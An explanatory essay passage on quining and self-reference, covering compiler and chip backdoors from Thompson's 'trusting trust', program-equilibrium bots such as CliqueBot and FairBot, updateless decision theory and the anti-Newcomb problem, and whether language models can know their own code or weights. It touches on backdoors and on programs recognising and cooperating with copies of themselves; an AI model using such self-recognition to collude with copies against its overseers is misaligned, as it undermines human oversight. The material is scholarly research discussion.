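Even the smallest seed runs on a processor, and usually on an existing operating system. Thompson warned that a backdoor in microcode, the lowest level of instructions inside a processor, would be almost impossible to detect. Wheeler replies that microcode is software, so we can test it in the same way if we have its source. Chips are harder to test because there is no simple way to tell whether two are identical, and manufacturers often keep the details secret even from the designers. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering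 Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* cites a sabotaged processor that University of Michigan researchers demonstrated in 2016. A single employee at a chip factory could carry out the sabotage. The page also cites a 2019 X-ray technique that may eventually let designers compare a finished chip with its design without destroying the chip.

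## How agents use their own source code to decide

Thompson's compiler used quining to reproduce a backdoor, but a program can also use quining to make decisions. In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses between actions, and some agents are programs. Such an agent may need its own source code when the result of its choice depends on someone who has read or run that code. For example, if an opponent reads the agent's code and cooperates only with certain programs, the agent needs to know its own code to predict the opponent's move.

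The simplest solution is to give the agent its source code as an input. Oesterheld (2022) mostly assumes this for convenience in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, but points out that the same results hold if agents receive only their opponents' code and obtain their own by quining.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without knowing the other's choice. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses these payoffs, with player 1's first:

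| | Player 2 plays C | Player 2 plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays C | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Player 1 plays D | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. If they play only once, two players who reason this way get 1 point each, although they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

In a program game, each player submits a program instead of a move. Each program receives the other's source code and prints C or D. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a pair of programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different program against the other's.

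R. Preston McAfee in 1984, J. V. Howard in 1988 and later Tennenholtz all described a program that cooperates if its opponent's source code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call it CliqueBot. In Python, the general template for quining gives:

```
s='s=%r;me=s%%s;print("C" if input()==me else "D")';me=s%s;print("C" if input()==me else "D")
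```

The first two instructions compute the program's own 93 characters and store them as `me`. The third reads the opponent's source code and compares it with `me`. Two copies of CliqueBot print C and earn 2 each. If one player submits anything else, CliqueBot prints D and that player earns at most 1, so the two copies are in equilibrium.

Adding a single space after the semicolon that follows the string's closing quotation mark ends this cooperation, even though Python ignores the space and the program runs as before. When the altered program plays against the original, the original prints D because its opponent's text differs from its own. But the altered program computes `me` from the unchanged string, so `me` is the original text, without the space. This matches its opponent's text, so the altered program prints C and earns 0, while the original earns 3.

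If we also insert the space at the same point inside the string, the altered program computes its own text correctly. It cooperates with its own copies, but it and the original defect against each other and earn 1 each. A programmer could give CliqueBot a list of other acceptable opponents, but would have to work out in advance which programs to include.

### FairBot and Löb's theorem

FairBot judges its opponent by behaviour instead of text. It searches for a proof that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. The idea comes from unpublished work by Vladimir Slepnev, and Barasz and colleagues developed it.

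The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. We can encode programs and proofs as numbers, then use the same axioms to prove facts about what programs do and which statements have proofs.

FairBot tries to prove that its opponent cooperates with it, meaning that the opponent prints C when its input is FairBot's source code. To write down this self-referential statement, FairBot needs its own source code, which it can get by quining. In the Python template, `f(me)` would search for a proof that the opponent's program prints C when given `me`.

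FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided that Peano arithmetic proves only true statements about programs. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each must first prove that the other will cooperate, which seems to suggest that both will fail to find a proof and defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do, without giving hints, and all of them got it wrong at first, as he had.

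In fact they cooperate, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955:

If Peano arithmetic proves "if P is provable, then P is true", then Peano arithmetic proves P.

"Provable" here means provable in Peano arithmetic. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only when it also proves P. This may be surprising, since we believe that Peano arithmetic proves only truths. For example, if it proved "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", it would also prove that 0 = 1.

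The two FairBots may have different source code, so call them FairBot 1 and FairBot 2. Let A be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and B the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1. The proof is short:

1. FairBot 1 cooperates if B is provable, and FairBot 2 cooperates if A is provable. Peano arithmetic can prove this from their source code.
2. Suppose that "A and B" is provable. Then A and B are each provable, so each FairBot finds the proof it needs and cooperates. A and B are therefore both true.
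3. Peano arithmetic can carry out the argument in step 2. It therefore proves "if 'A and B' is provable, then A and B are true".
4. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves "A and B". Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate.

This proof does not depend on the exact text of either program, so two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. Two FairBots that use different axioms also cooperate in some cases.

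The proof depends on what the programs search for. CupodBot cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects. Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though their rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that exchanging C and D throughout both programs also exchanges them in the result. This exchange turns two FairBots, which cooperate with each other, into two CupodBots. When FairBot meets CupodBot, FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

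These results concern versions that give up after checking all proofs of up to k characters, since an unlimited search might never end. Barasz and colleagues had already described such a version of FairBot and stated that it cooperates with itself if k is large enough. Critch later gave a detailed argument for this. Duclaux and colleagues checked proof-based program games, including this case, in the proof-checking language Lean. Where a result depends on an unsettled question about proof length, they include the dependence in the theorem. Levine's *Math for AI Safety* (2026) lists the size of k as an open problem and notes that Critch's original argument needs a repair.

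FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and so earns 2 when it could have earned 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. It cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. For the second proof, it may assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Without that assumption, it could not rule out FairBot finding a proof that the defecting program cooperates, because an inconsistent system proves everything. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against a program that always cooperates.

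Another version of FairBot runs its opponent and copies the result. If two programs did only this, each would simulate the other simulating it, without end. To prevent this, Oesterheld's version cooperates immediately with a small probability ε and otherwise runs its opponent. When two copies meet, one simulation in the chain eventually cooperates without running its opponent, and every program above it copies that answer. With ε at 5%, this takes 20 runs on average. A program that always defects against this one earns 1 + 2ε points on average, less than the 2 points for mutual cooperation as long as ε is below one half. Oesterheld proved that this program and the proof-based FairBots cooperate with each other. CliqueBot defects against all of them.

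### Finding oneself in the world

An agent's source code can also matter outside program games. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor called Omega offers a player an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box. The player may take both boxes or only the closed one. Omega has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted the player would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

Suppose that the player is a program with source code A, and that Omega makes its prediction by running A. In simplified form, this world is itself a program, in which `run(A)` stands for A's answer:

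```
box = 1000000 if run(A) == "one" else 0
total = box if run(A) == "one" else box + 1000
```

The first line contains Omega's simulation and the second contains the player's actual choice. Causal decision theory considers only what a choice causes, so it treats the first line as settled and recommends taking both boxes, which adds $1,000 whatever the closed box contains. But A gives the same answer in both lines, so an agent that takes both boxes finds the closed box empty and gets only $1,000.

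Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent chooses the best overall policy for its program, wherever that program runs. The agent obtains its source code by quining and looks for that code in its description of the world. Here it finds A in both lines, so it compares answering "one" in both, which yields $1,000,000, with answering "two" in both, which yields $1,000, and takes only the closed box.

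A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible observation. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, write UDT's choice of policy, π*, as follows:

π* = the policy π that maximises E(u | π* = π)

Here u is a number measuring how good the outcome is, and E is its expected value under the agent's beliefs before it observes anything. The definition is circular because π* appears on both sides. Demski and colleagues note that quines resolve this, because the program can compute its own source code and use it to refer to itself.

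An early version of UDT chose each action separately, which can go wrong when the same program runs more than once. In an example from Demski and colleagues, an agent presses a green or a red button, forgets doing so, learns that it is now choosing for the second time, and presses a button again. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. An agent that chooses each action separately may press red because it expects its other choice to be red, while an agent that chooses the whole policy at once presses green both times.

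### The anti-Newcomb problem

Vanessa Kosoy argues in *Identity and quining in UDT* that source code is the wrong way for an agent to locate itself. Her example, a version of which others had posed earlier, is a Newcomb problem in which Omega ignores the player. It simulates a UDT agent in the player's place and fills the closed box according to that agent's choice. If U is the source code of the UDT agent, the world becomes:

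```
box = 1000000 if run(U) == "one" else 0
total = box if run(A) == "one" else box + 1000
```

If the player is the UDT agent, A and U are the same text. The agent finds its own source code in both lines, takes only the closed box and gets $1,000,000. A player that uses causal decision theory takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000, because the simulated UDT agent's choice has already filled the closed box. A UDT agent that could rewrite itself before this problem would therefore do so.

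Kosoy proposes that an agent define itself by its origin. She calls whatever produced the agent its precursor, which may be a programmer or an earlier version of the agent. The agent works out which program its precursor should have produced, and then acts as that program would. Omega's simulated agent did not come from the player's precursor, so the player treats the simulated agent's choice as fixed and takes both boxes.

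This first version needs no quining, but it has a flaw. If Omega simulates an agent that uses Kosoy's own rule, the player may suspect that its precursor would produce the same kind of agent, which would again link the player's choice to the simulated one. Kosoy avoids this by having the player imagine that its precursor produced a plain table of observations and actions. One of her later versions, meant to save computing time, reintroduces quining.

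Several readers objected that for any algorithm we can invent a world in which it loses. One of them, KnaveOfAllTrades, imagined a proton beam that destroys any computer running a given algorithm. Kosoy replied that the beam punishes the algorithm whatever it decides, whereas in her problem the payoff depends only on the decision. She conceded that Omega could also punish anyone who makes the same choice as a particular algorithm. But if that algorithm chooses at random, no other agent can do better than it.

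Another reader, V_V, answered that Omega could predict the agent's probabilities and punish the agent for them. To handle the hardest version of this objection, Kosoy had to assume that all copies of the agent share random bits hidden from Omega. V_V thought this defeated the purpose of a predictor. Kosoy replied that her approach would still cover many problems, including Newcomb's.

A reader called Manfred disagreed on a more basic point. Kosoy calls the correct decision theory XDT, whatever it turns out to be, and expects an XDT agent to take both boxes when Omega simulates an XDT agent, which gets it only $1,000. Manfred thought it should take one box and get $1,000,000. Kosoy answered that the correct algorithm is the one a rational precursor would build. The precursor cannot change what XDT recommends, so the closed box will be empty and no agent it builds can get more than $1,000.

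UDT and XDT fail in different ways. When Omega simulates a UDT agent, a UDT player gets $1,000,000, but another player would get more. When it simulates an XDT agent, an XDT player gets only $1,000, but no other player would do better. Kosoy's argument is convincing if we judge an algorithm against other algorithms in the same world, but less so if we judge it by how much it earns when Omega simulates that same algorithm.

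One reader worried that agents identifying themselves by origin would stop cooperating with their copies in program games. Kosoy replied that two agents with similar precursors would still cooperate, because what one precursor produces determines what the other does. Dai pointed out that an agent with more computing power than its precursor could work out what the precursor actually produced, and would then have to reason from assumptions it knew to be false. Kosoy suggested limiting that part of the calculation to the precursor's computing power, but said she needed to think more about it.

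### What a quined description leaves out

Quining gives a program its source code, but not the values in its memory, its input or the step it has reached. A program can often inspect some of these directly. If it has a record of all its past inputs, it can run its own source code from the start to reconstruct an earlier state, although its actual state keeps changing while it does this.

A program also cannot check from inside that its description of itself is true. The CliqueBot with one extra space outside the string goes through the same steps as the original when it receives the same input. Any test built into both programs would therefore give the same answer in both, although `me` is correct in one and wrong in the other. To detect the error, the program would have to read its own file or get its text from another outside source.

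Several quines can satisfy the same definition. "Cooperate only with your exact text" describes both the original CliqueBot and the version with a space in both places, but these two defect against each other. Programmers could also write many UDT agents with different source code. If each recognises only exact copies of itself, an Omega that simulates one of them will pay $1,001,000 to a different one. A UDT agent's result in the anti-Newcomb problem therefore depends on which agent's source code Omega simulates.

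An agent that acts only on proofs would like to prove that whatever its later self proves is true, but Löb's theorem prevents a consistent system from proving this about itself in general. Demski and colleagues avoid this obstacle by using agents that reason with probabilities, and sketch conditions under which a UDT agent gains nothing by modifying itself.

### What carries over to language models

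A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The code that runs the network is comparatively short and reveals little about what the model will do, so a model that obtained this code by quining would learn little about itself.

Agents built on language models also contain ordinary code that calls the model, stores information and operates tools. Zhang and colleagues say that the recursion theorem applies directly to this code, but that a complete description of the agent must also include the model. They find no established evidence that deployed models can read or control their own weights, which are far too large for a model to take in at once.

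Zhang and colleagues used the theorem to construct a program that simulates its own source code for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and outputs a modified program. They then reviewed experiments by others to see whether language models can do anything comparable, and concluded that models have only "quasi-introspection", a partial and unreliable knowledge of themselves. The experiments had conflicting results. Binder and colleagues found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict that behaviour, but Song and colleagues tested 21 models and found no such privileged access.

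Computers store weights as finite strings of bits, which a program can copy exactly, and Norton's network reproduces its own weights without error. This casts doubt on Zhang and colleagues' further argument that a network can describe its weights only approximately because weights are numbers and not symbols. The obstacle for language models is instead that they have no access to their weights.

Chang and Lipson (2018), in *Neural Network Quine*, tried to train a network to output its own weights. A network's last layer normally has more weights than the network has outputs, so it cannot output all its weights at once. So theirs took the position of one weight as input and returned that weight's value. It had to reproduce 20,100 weights, but not its fixed set of random connections.

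They measured the error as the sum of the squared differences between each weight and the network's output for that weight. The error started at 90.16, and ordinary training reduced it to 32.10. Alternating training with a step that replaced all the weights with the network's outputs reduced it to 0.86, an average difference of about 0.0065 per weight. Only a network whose weights were all zero reached an error of exactly zero, a trivial solution much like the empty file.

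A second network had to classify handwritten digits as well as copy itself. It got 90.41% right, compared with 96.33% for the same network trained only on digits, and its copying worsened as training continued. Neither network is a quine in the strict sense, since both take input and copy inexactly. Unlike a quine, they also contain no stored text to use twice.

Two later projects avoid using network weights by having language models write programs. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains why one network cannot easily take another's weights as input. The first network would have to be large enough to process the second's weights, and the second would then have to grow to process the first's. Also, networks with very different weights can behave the same way.

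They instead gave OpenAI's o4-mini the source code of one player's program and had it write the other player's program, then improve that program using scores and error messages. In three simple coordination games, the programs quickly reached the best joint result. In a harder game, where two players had to collect food together on a grid, results varied widely and fell in the later stages. These programs do not need quining because the model reads the other player's code before the game, and the finished program does not take that code as input.

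*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested how well models could predict from source code whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden and 84.2% of the time when every name in the code was replaced with a meaningless string.

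Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had the model Kimi K2 write programs for both sides of repeated games. Each program received its opponent's source code, and the model could rewrite its program between matches after seeing the opponent's previous one. The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma they also became simpler, and many became variants of tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move and doesn't need the opponent's source code.
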